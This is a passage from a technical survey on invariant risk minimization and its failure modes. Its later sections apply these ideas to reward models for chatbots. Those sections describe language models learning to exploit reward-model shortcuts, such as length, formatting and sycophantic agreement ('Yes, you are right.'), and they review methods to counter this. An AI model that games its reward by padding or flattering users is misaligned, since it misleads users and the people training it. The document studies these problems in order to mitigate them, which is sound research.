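The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that overlap so little that the representation can memorise them. Collecting environments that cover the whole range of conditions in which people will use the model could address this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training would then do about as well as training with the penalty.

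### Predictors that pass the relaxed test

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all of a model's predictions by one number would lower the error. Kamath and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, a predictor can pass this test while violating the full constraint.

A simplified version of Colored MNIST has only two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In one example, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. This looks easier than the original problem, because the digit predicts the label better than the colour does in both training environments.

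Let a be the model's output when both bits point to label 1, and b its output when the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1. Reversing both bits reverses the output. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment where colour is wrong with probability β if

0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b = β[0.8(a² − b²) − (a − b)]

If this holds for two values of β, the left side and the bracket must both be zero, so it holds for every β. Additional environments of this kind therefore rule nothing out. There are four solutions for (a, b):

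- (0, 0), which always predicts zero
- (0.8, 0.8), which uses only the digit
- (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), which use both bits

The third solution passes because two errors cancel. In the first training environment, the model outputs 0.956 when the bits agree, where the average label is 0.946, and 0.294 when the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1, where the average label is 0.385. The first output is too extreme and the second too cautious, so no single multiplier improves both. The solution fails the full constraint, which compares the model with classifiers that can adjust each output separately.

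Kamath and colleagues report these losses (half the squared error):

| Environment | Ordinary training | Full constraint | Relaxed constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour right 80% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Colour right 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Colour right 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The relaxed version selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which depends more on colour than the ordinarily trained model does. Raising the penalty weight λ moves IRMv1 towards this solution and so makes it rely more on colour. All three models' predictions follow the digit and are right 90% of the time. Colour changes only their confidence, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

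The failure was milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks with each method 100 times, using random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. On a version that matched the two-bit example, the two methods were about equal, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

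A natural fix is to allow a richer classifier on top of the representation, as the game between environments does. But when several invariant predictors exist, even the full constraint does not guarantee that IRM chooses the best one. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere and another has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM chooses the second predictor, although its loss approaches 0.50 in the worst case.

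A very strict penalty can also rule out every useful predictor, because sampling noise makes even a stable feature look slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues started with three environments in which the relaxed constraint led to the right predictor. When they changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, the only remaining solution was to predict zero.

Results from Huh and Baidya look like this kind of collapse. With an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69 on all three classification tasks, the same as a model that always gives each label a 50% chance. Their augmented Lagrangian lowered the test loss on two of the tasks. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing λ at a suitable rate as the amount of data grows may avoid the problem.

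### Large networks that fit the training data perfectly

A network with enough weights can classify most training pictures by colour and memorise the exceptions. Its training error is then close to zero in every environment. No other classifier can do noticeably better in any of them, so the invariance penalty is also close to zero, even though the network still uses colour on new pictures.

Logistic loss makes this easy to calculate. If the label is 1 or −1, the margin m is the label times the model's output, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its derivative with respect to IRMv1's multiplier is −m/(1 + e^m). If every example in an environment has the same margin, the penalty is the square of this:

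| Margin | Loss | Squared derivative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 |

Raising λ does not help much. At a margin of 10, even λ = 100,000 adds only about 0.02 to the loss, and the network can reduce that further by increasing the margin.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove more generally that a low training error guarantees a low penalty, whichever features the model used to achieve it. If the total training error is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative can change as the multiplier changes. This holds because the error cannot be negative, and if it is close to zero, a steep slope would soon take it below zero.

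A penalty near zero is therefore not evidence of invariance. When Yoshida and Slavakis trained a network on Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty approached zero over the last 50 passes through the data. Two modified versions had higher penalties but were more accurate in the test environment.

Group DRO has the same weakness, as described earlier. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) removes connections from the network to limit its ability to fit the data. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) applies the penalty to a distribution over models instead of a single model. In tests by Yoshida and Slavakis, the Bayesian version averaged 68.8% accuracy over four image datasets, only slightly above IRMv1's 68.2%.

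### Causal features that already determine the label

Colored MNIST is unusual because a quarter of its labels are wrong, which gives colour information about the final label that the digit lacks. When people label photographs of animals by looking at them, the animal usually contains all the information the picture has about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) shows that invariance alone cannot select the right predictor in such cases. It cites an earlier experiment in which IRM did no better than ordinary training on a version of Colored MNIST where colour added no information about the label beyond what the digit gave.

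Suppose a causal feature x₁ always equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and a shortcut x₂ is also 1 or −1 but matches the label at a different rate in each environment. A classifier that outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is always right if w₁ > |w₂|. Classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) therefore make no errors in any of these environments, so both satisfy the invariance constraint when the loss is the number of errors. Even infinitely many such environments could not distinguish them. But if x₂ is −5 in a new environment, the second classifier misclassifies an example with label 1.

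Ahuja and colleagues prove that ordinary training and IRM can fail in this way when the shortcut takes values outside its training range. If the new environments contain only combinations of features that occurred in training, both methods are safe, even if they use the shortcut. If the causal features can also take new values, no method can guarantee success, because several boundaries separate the training examples equally well but classify new examples differently. Linear regression does not have this limitation, because its numerical labels can determine the causal weights exactly.

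One repair adds an information bottleneck, which favours representations that contain the least information while still predicting the label. If the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, a representation containing both the causal feature and the shortcut has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. A representation containing only the causal feature has an entropy of 1 bit and makes no errors, so the bottleneck selects it.

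But compression alone can select a shortcut. For example, the label might depend, with some noise, on whether two causal bits match, while a single shortcut bit copies the label more accurately. The shortcut then takes 1 bit, compared with 2 for the causes. An invariance constraint can rule out the shortcut because its accuracy varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas by adding γ·Var(Φ) to the IRMv1 objective, where γ sets the strength of the compression. They use the variance of the output instead of its entropy because the variance limits the entropy and is much easier to calculate.

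These are some of their results on artificial linear tasks with three training environments. The first row gives the squared error and the others the share of wrong answers. "Oracle" is a model trained on data in which the shortcut had been shuffled:

| Task | Ordinary | IRM | Compression only | Both | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, causes partly determine the label | 13.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
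| Classification, causes fully determine the label | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Classification, causes partly determine the label | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The combined method performs almost as well as the better of its two parts on the first two tasks, but none of the methods works on the third. Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows how much information the causes contain about the label. The user still has to set the strength of both penalties. On one image dataset, the combined method did worse than compression alone, which the researchers attribute to tuning.

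Compression can also speed up training. In the example with x₁ and x₂, gradient descent without compression stops using the shortcut, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for one choice of settings, when training with compression has reduced the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the causal weight to 0.001, the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

### Environments that differ too little

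A shortcut can appear stable because nothing in the training data disturbs it much. Yoshida and Slavakis tested this with five causes and five effects of a label. The causes and the noise in the effects had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one training environment, and of 2, 1 or 0.6 in the other. The table gives the mean squared error in the learned weights. The correct weights are 1 for every cause and 0 for every effect:

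| Standard deviations | IRMv1, causes | IRMv1, effects | Extrapolated, causes | Extrapolated, effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.56 |

IRMv1 got steadily worse as the environments became more alike. Yoshida and Slavakis propose two repairs, both of which imitate environments more extreme than the real ones. The "extrapolated" columns show one of them. REx does something similar with errors, averaging them across environments with some negative weights. This does not work directly with the IRMv1 penalty, which squares an average and so does not combine linearly across environments. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging.

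One version of their method then gives the environment with the largest penalty extra weight and the others negative weight. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the combined penalty is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one. The second version sums the penalties and also penalises their variance.

The repair clearly helped in the middle row of the table. In the first row, results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. In the last row, the method's error on the causes was 1.01, while a model that gave every cause zero weight would have an error of 1. The environments were apparently too similar for either method to find the causes.

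On Colored MNIST, the version that penalises variance raised the accuracy of a standard image network from 64.7% to 68.1%. On two more realistic image datasets, it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Squaring before averaging also means that the penalty is no longer zero for the causal rule if the label contains noise. In the three-variable example from the first section, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the causal rule has a penalty of 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other if the noise is Gaussian. The pooled rule, which relies mostly on X₂, has penalties of about 73 and 148. The modified penalty would therefore favour the pooled rule, even though the original one favours the causal rule.

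### Missing environment labels

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL that infers the environments in three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep the model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments that make its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
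3. Train a new model with IRM or Group DRO on these environments.

The second step looks for the division of examples into environments under which the reference model seems least invariant. If the model uses only colour, this division puts the examples whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The rule "red means 1" is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second.

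Using the label to divide the data is dangerous in general, and ICP, for example, fails when environments are defined by an effect of the label. It is safe in Colored MNIST because whether colour and label agree depends only on a separate random flip, which is independent of the digit and its label.

Creager and colleagues report the following results, in per cent. The Colored MNIST column gives accuracy in the test environment, and the other two give accuracy in the worst group. Waterbirds is the collection of pasted birds described earlier, and CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not:

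| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 13.8 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| Inferred environments | 68.4 | 78.7 | 67.0 |
| True environments or groups | 65.5 | 84.6 | 69.8 |

On Colored MNIST, the inferred environments worked better than the original ones because colour predicts the label well in both originals, while its reliability differs much more between the inferred environments. The Waterbirds and CivilComments results are closer to practical use because they involve bird photographs and real text, although the Waterbirds backgrounds are artificial. But Creager and colleagues chose settings for CivilComments using worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels in the validation data.

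EIIL works only if its reference model relies on the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST, ordinary training learned the digit's shape instead. EIIL then looked for environments in which shape seemed unstable, and the final model generalised poorly. On Waterbirds, stopping the reference model's training early helped, probably because networks learn simple features such as background colour first. Users of EIIL still have to know or guess that the easily learned feature is the spurious one.

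Lin and colleagues used the two worlds described in the first section to show that no algorithm can avoid such a guess using only inputs and labels. Their method, ZIN, therefore uses additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. It learns a function that uses this information to assign examples to environments. To judge an assignment, ZIN trains a separate classifier for each environment and measures how much better these perform than one shared classifier. It trains the assignment function to increase this difference and, at the same time, trains the representation to reduce it. EIIL, by contrast, keeps the environments fixed once the reference model has determined them.

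Lin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions on the additional information in a fairly general setting. Roughly, the shortcut must change as this information varies, while the link between the causes and the label stays the same. The date of a photograph might work if backgrounds changed over the years, but not if people also changed their definition of the label.

### Invariant structure that is hard to compute

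Causal features may be hard to find even with enough data from suitable environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the right direction from a moderate amount of data, but every polynomial-time algorithm fails if a certain assumption is true.

Zhou and colleagues assume that some sparse prediction problems are hard, meaning that the label depends on a combination of a few features hidden among many and no fast algorithm can find that combination. They add one more feature to such a problem, a noisy copy of the label whose strength varies between environments. Any fast algorithm that found the invariant direction in the enlarged problem would also solve the original one, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for the argument.

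The assumption is plausible but unproven. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but they don't claim that it follows from the usual assumption about that problem. Also, the hard part of their construction is finding any predictive direction, while the added shortcut is easy to detect. The theorem therefore shows less about removing shortcuts than the paper's title suggests.

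Their result on sample size has more practical use. For a linear model with Gaussian noise in which the label produces the unstable features, the amount of data needed per environment is, up to a constant,

n* = k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

Here d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of stable dimensions and |E| the number of environments. The separation γ measures how differently the environments shift the unstable features. With much less data than n*, no method can reliably recover the stable directions. Halving γ quadruples n*, so collecting more data from similar environments is an inefficient substitute for finding environments that differ more.

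The formula also assumes that the differences between environments cover every unstable direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for their linear model. A few very different environments are therefore not always enough, although they may be if the unstable features vary in only a few directions.

Zhou and colleagues suggest checking the data before blaming the training method. They suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label in each environment, taking the difference between the highest and lowest values, and then taking the median of these differences over all features. For a network, one can use its learned features. In the three-variable example, the correlation between X₁ and Y is 0.707 in both environments, while that between X₂ and Y is 0.976 in one and 0.988 in the other. The shortcut's correlation changes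 by only 0.012 between environments, which helps explain why λ had to be so large.

In artificial data with 20 features, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that a method found from 20% to 100%. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search. On Colored MNIST and two other image datasets, accuracy in the worst group also rose with the diversity of the environments.

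When colour was equally reliable in both Colored MNIST environments, IRM still had a worst-group accuracy of 61%, compared with 54% for ordinary training. This doesn't fit the theory, because the penalty had no difference between environments to use. It may have helped simply by making the model less confident.

### When IRM does find the right predictor

Kamath and colleagues also prove a positive result for inputs and labels with finitely many possible values. They assume that the probabilities in each environment are an analytic function of some underlying setting, such as how often colour is wrong. An analytic function is smooth, and any small piece of its curve determines the rest. Under this assumption, almost any two environments are enough to identify the representations that satisfy the full constraint in every environment the function describes. For the relaxed constraint, their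 proof needs a continuous range of training environments. If the function is continuous but not analytic, even that range may not be enough, because the probabilities can behave differently outside it.

We can know which predictors are invariant without knowing which of them has the lowest worst-case error, as the example with losses of 0.47 and 0.50 showed. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2024) proves that solving the constrained IRM problem minimises the out-of-distribution error under certain conditions on the training environments and the dimension of the representation. This supports the original idea behind IRM, but it does not show that training with IRMv1 solves the constrained problem.

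Changes to the training procedure may narrow that gap. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) recommend training with small batches and propose BLOC-IRM, which keeps separate steps for the representation and the classifiers instead of replacing the constraint with a single penalty. In Yoshida and Slavakis's comparison on four image datasets, BLOC-IRM scored 67.2% on Colored MNIST, higher than IRMv1, but averaged 64.2% over all four, lower than IRMv1.

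## Applying these methods to language models and reward models

People who compare a chatbot's answers usually choose the better one, but length and flattery also influence them. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use its scores to train the chatbot's language model. If the reward model learns to give answers higher scores for being long or flattering, the chatbot can learn to write that way.

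A reward model r gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It is usually trained under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

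Padding, bold text and agreement with the user can predict which answer people choose, even though none of them in itself makes an answer better. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that if the longer answer won 80% of comparisons, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy just by always picking the longer answer. In the paper's training data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time.

The cow classifier fails when someone uses it in a new place. A reward model's shortcuts can fail even in the same setting, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores well. Suppose quality and length vary independently among a model's answers, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is their sum. Keeping the highest-scoring of 64 answers then raises both quality and length by about 1.7 on average, whereas a reward that measured quality alone would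 raise quality by about 2.3.

### A penalty for each known bias

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. In its causal diagram, people's choices depend on the true quality of an answer and also directly on an unwanted factor Z, such as length. The diagram implies that a counterfactually invariant reward, one that would stay the same if only Z changed, must be independent of Z.

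To enforce this for length, they sort the answers into M bins and compare the distributions of rewards in every pair of bins using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The training loss is

−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. A second version, which Wang and colleagues call conditional, applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. They tested both versions on Llama-3 8B, an open model from 2024.

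**Sycophancy.** Wang and colleagues used prompts containing a question and a user's tentative answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the sycophancy rate was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The ranking is more reliable than the exact rates, because the paper is inconsistent about whether it counts prompts where any of 50 responses contained the phrase or only those where all did. More importantly, the user's tentative answer was always correct, so although the penalty suppressed the phrase, the test doesn't show that it would stop a model from endorsing a false claim.

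Both versions gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Reward models trained with a larger λ ranked shorter answers higher.

**Concepts.** Wang and colleagues altered three sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The language model then had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, in per cent, and bias is the average size of their bias score, for which zero is best:

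| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional | Bias: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets, but on IMDB it also produced the worst classifier, which did only slightly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

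**Discrimination.** The experiment sorted conversations that mention demographic groups into 60 bins and measured how strongly race, gender and age affected the trained model's decisions. The average effect fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. However, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender in the implicit-bias tests from 0.181 to 0.264.

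### Splitting the representation

The MMD penalty requires someone to name and measure each bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a method called CausalRM. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into an embedding h. An encoder then splits h into a "causal" part z_c with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" part z_nc with 512. Only z_c feeds into the reward. The loss is

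L_pref + λ₁KL_c + λ₂KL_nc + λ₃L_rec − λ₄L_adv

- **L_pref** is the ordinary preference loss, computed from z_c alone.
- **KL_c and KL_nc** limit how much information each part can carry, by penalising its distance from a standard normal distribution.
- **L_rec** is the squared error in reconstructing h from the two parts together, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
- **L_adv** is the loss of a second predictor, the adversary, which tries to predict people's choices from z_nc.

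The adversary learns to minimize L_adv, while the encoder learns to maximize it. A "gradient reversal" layer between them flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to remove from z_nc whatever helps the adversary.

It is unclear why this should put length in the non-causal part, z_nc. If people favour long answers, length predicts their choices, so the adversary pushes it out of z_nc and the preference loss tends to keep it in the causal part, z_c. The limit on information counteracts this, but it discourages any weakly predictive feature, causal or not. As described in the first section, Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the invariant features without further assumptions.

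Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, under further conditions. The non-causal features must vary enough between environments, and the learned causal part must have the same distribution in all of them. But the loss above does not use environments, so nothing in training enforces the second condition.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On solutions to mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues sorted the preferred answers by length, averaged the normalised reward in each bin, and took the standard deviation of these averages. They compared CausalRM with versions that lack one component, with the MMD penalty, and with ODIN, an earlier method that separates the reward into a quality score and a length score. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher:

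| Reward model | Spread across length bins | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1 | 85.6 |
| CausalRM without the adversary | 0.13 | 67.0 | 81.5 |
| One information-limited part, no split | 0.14 | 66.1 | 82.5 |
| MMD penalty on length | 0.09 | 69.3 | 83.6 |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8 | 83.2 |

An ordinary reward model had accuracies of 67.9% and 83.0%. The MMD penalty improved accuracy slightly over this baseline when another group tested it, though that group was promoting its own competing method.

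A small spread could also come from a reward model that hardly responds to anything. To check this, Yang and colleagues replaced the correct final answer in solutions to mathematics problems with a wrong one, leaving the rest unchanged. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. So CausalRM was less sensitive to length and more sensitive to correctness, although it still failed to penalise about one wrong answer in seven.

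They also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected dialogue answers, then tested on data where it was equally common in both. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%. CausalRM's small drop is surprising because the phrase predicted people's choices well in training and the loss doesn't mark it as non-causal.

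The improvement carried over to the language models trained with these rewards. On similar data, the model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model. On other datasets, the figures were 89.6% and 83.1%. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the CausalRM-trained model in 54.8% of comparisons on similar data and the other model in 12.1%, and the rest were ties. The method seems to depend heavily on its limits on information. Without either of them, accuracy on the planted-phrase test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

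### Re-paired and edited preferences

Liu and colleagues change the data instead. They assume that people's choices depend on how well an answer fits its prompt and possibly on "artifacts", which are properties of the answer that don't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold text. If good fit and artifacts always occur together, we can't tell from ordinary preference data, however much we have, whether the artifacts affect people's choices.

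Their remedy, robust reward model training (RRM), borrows answers from other prompts and labels the new pairs by rule:

1. If only one of the two answers belongs to the prompt, that answer wins, even if people originally rejected it.
2. If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight from the first rule and six from the second. Suppose bold text appears in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, independently. When only one answer in an original pair has bold text, that answer wins 94% of the time. Adding all 14 new pairs lowers this to 54%, counting a tie as half a win. The same happens to every other artifact, without anyone having to identify it.

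Liu and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, which increased the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. However, a flexible reward model could fit the new pairs perfectly and still choose the longer answer when both are on topic. It would only have to learn to pick the on-topic answer when there is just one and call a tie when there is none.

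Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine re-pairing with edited answers in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, with the loss

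−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues also re-ran RRM, which gives a partial replication. Both groups started from the same open model, Gemma-2-9B, but used different preference data. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in per cent:

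| Category | Ordinary (Liu) | RRM (Liu) | Ordinary (Srivastava) | RRM (Srivastava) | Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 51.5 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

In both studies, RRM raised average accuracy and accuracy on difficult chat, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary chat. It raised accuracy on safety and lowered it on reasoning in the original study, but did the opposite in the second. Crome's lead over RRM depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, Crome led by only 1.1 points on average and did worse than RRM on difficult chat.

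Rewriting an answer to change only its style would teach invariance more directly. Srivastava and colleagues tried this with paraphrases, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content too. Placing answers under an unrelated question avoids this problem because it leaves their text unchanged. On a test with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases or irrelevant added text, Crome's accuracy was still about a fifth lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's dropped slightly more.

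### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the language model itself. It addresses cases where training on a narrow task might also teach the model something unwanted that appears outside the task. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task in the ordinary way, and record how its internal activations change.
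2. Find the main directions of change, either with principal component analysis or with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable components.
3. Select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the task again, removing these directions from its activations at selected layers.

If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted directions, the last step replaces an activation h with

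h − QQᵀh

For example, if h is (2, 1) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). Later layers receive the same input whatever the first number was, so fine-tuning cannot lower the loss by changing that number. The aim is to make the model learn the task without using the concept, so that the concept doesn't affect its behaviour elsewhere. CAFT removes the information during fine-tuning, whereas the concept erasure described earlier removes it from finished embeddings.

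As with linear erasure, the model may still encode the concept nonlinearly, and later layers may reconstruct it. Someone also has to identify which directions represent the concept. The largest changes in activations may come from the task itself, and removing those would make the task harder to learn.

*Inoculation Adapters* uses a variant of CAFT as a baseline, with directions from a different source. It compares the original model with one that has an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained on data from outside the task, and takes the top five principal components of the difference at each layer as candidate directions. The paper's own method uses the same outside data, so the comparison is fairer, but the baseline is not a direct replication of CAFT.

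An alternative called preventative steering instead adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then no longer needs to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose fitting the data requires a trait to have strength 3 and the model starts at 0. If the trainer adds 3, the weights don't have to change, and the trait returns to 0 when the trainer stops. Ablation holds the trait at 0 throughout, so the model has to fit the data some other way, which may be impossible if every training example shows the trait.

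### When length or agreement is a sign of quality

A complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one, so the reward should ignore padding but not everything that makes an answer long. Counterfactual invariance captures this distinction if "changing the length" means changing it while keeping the content the same. Wang and colleagues note that it is very hard to produce a 50-word version of a 100-word response, so they penalise statistical dependence on length instead. But that penalty doesn't distinguish length that comes from padding from length that comes from content.

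If good answers tend to be longer because they cover more, a reward that is independent of length has limited accuracy, as in the earlier example of enforcing the wrong condition. The conditional penalty avoids this problem when the labels record true quality.

However, the conditional penalty can go wrong when people's choices themselves favour length. In a hypothetical case, good and bad answers are equally common at each length, and people approve all the good long answers, 80% of the good short ones, 40% of the bad long ones and none of the bad short ones. Only 71% of the approved long answers are then good, compared with all of the approved short ones. The conditional penalty would penalise a perfect measure of quality here, because that measure would give approved short answers higher scores on average. When good answers tend to be longer and people also favour length for its own sake,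 neither version of the penalty is right.

Evidence from trained models is hard to interpret for the same reason. Liu and colleagues trained language models with several reward models and had an automatic judge compare their answers with GPT-4's:

| Reward model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
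| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

ODIN scores lower than the ordinary reward model on the raw win rate but much higher on the length-adjusted one. Its lower raw score may mean that its answers lost useful content, or that the judge prefers long answers. RRM beats the ordinary reward model on both measures, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement, but it gains only 2 points on the raw win rate, compared with 19 on the adjusted one.

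The direction of the bias can also vary. On mathematics problems, the baseline reward models that Yang and colleagues tested scored longer solutions lower, so a fixed length penalty would have made the bias worse.

Agreement raises a similar problem. If users are right 70% of the time, an accurate model agrees with them 70% of the time. The reward for agreeing should depend on whether the user is right, so someone has to check the facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality in their method means what the user believes to be true.

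### Biases nobody has listed

The MMD penalty and ODIN can only remove biases that someone has named. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of unwanted attributes from methods that strengthen the influence of wanted ones. Crome's edited answers do the latter, so nobody has to list the biases, but a language model has to list the wanted attributes correctly. If that model treats a confident tone as accuracy, its edits will train the reward model to do the same.

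Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the error from training on such edits grows only slowly with the number of unwanted attributes. One assumption is that the unwanted attributes are not caused by the wanted ones. Length violates this assumption when a more complete answer has to be longer, and Crome relies on its unrelated-question ties for these cases.

RRM can handle artifacts that nobody has listed, but only if they are properties of the answers alone, such as bold text and stock phrases. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so RRM treats agreement as part of how well the answer fits its prompt. When RRM pairs a flattering answer with one from another prompt, it marks the flattering answer as better.

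Best-of-N selection is more likely to expose unlisted biases as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer with some rare feature that the reward model overrates. Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers that Crome and an ordinary reward model selected. Crome won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9% at N = 4, and won 44.8% and lost 21.9% at N = 32. They take Crome's consistent gains across values of N as evidence of its robustness to rare biases. Crome's advantage held steady but did not grow, since it won about two-thirds of the untied comparisons at every N they tried, and the gap between wins and losses widened only because there were fewer ties. The test also would not reveal any bias that GPT-4 shares with Crome.

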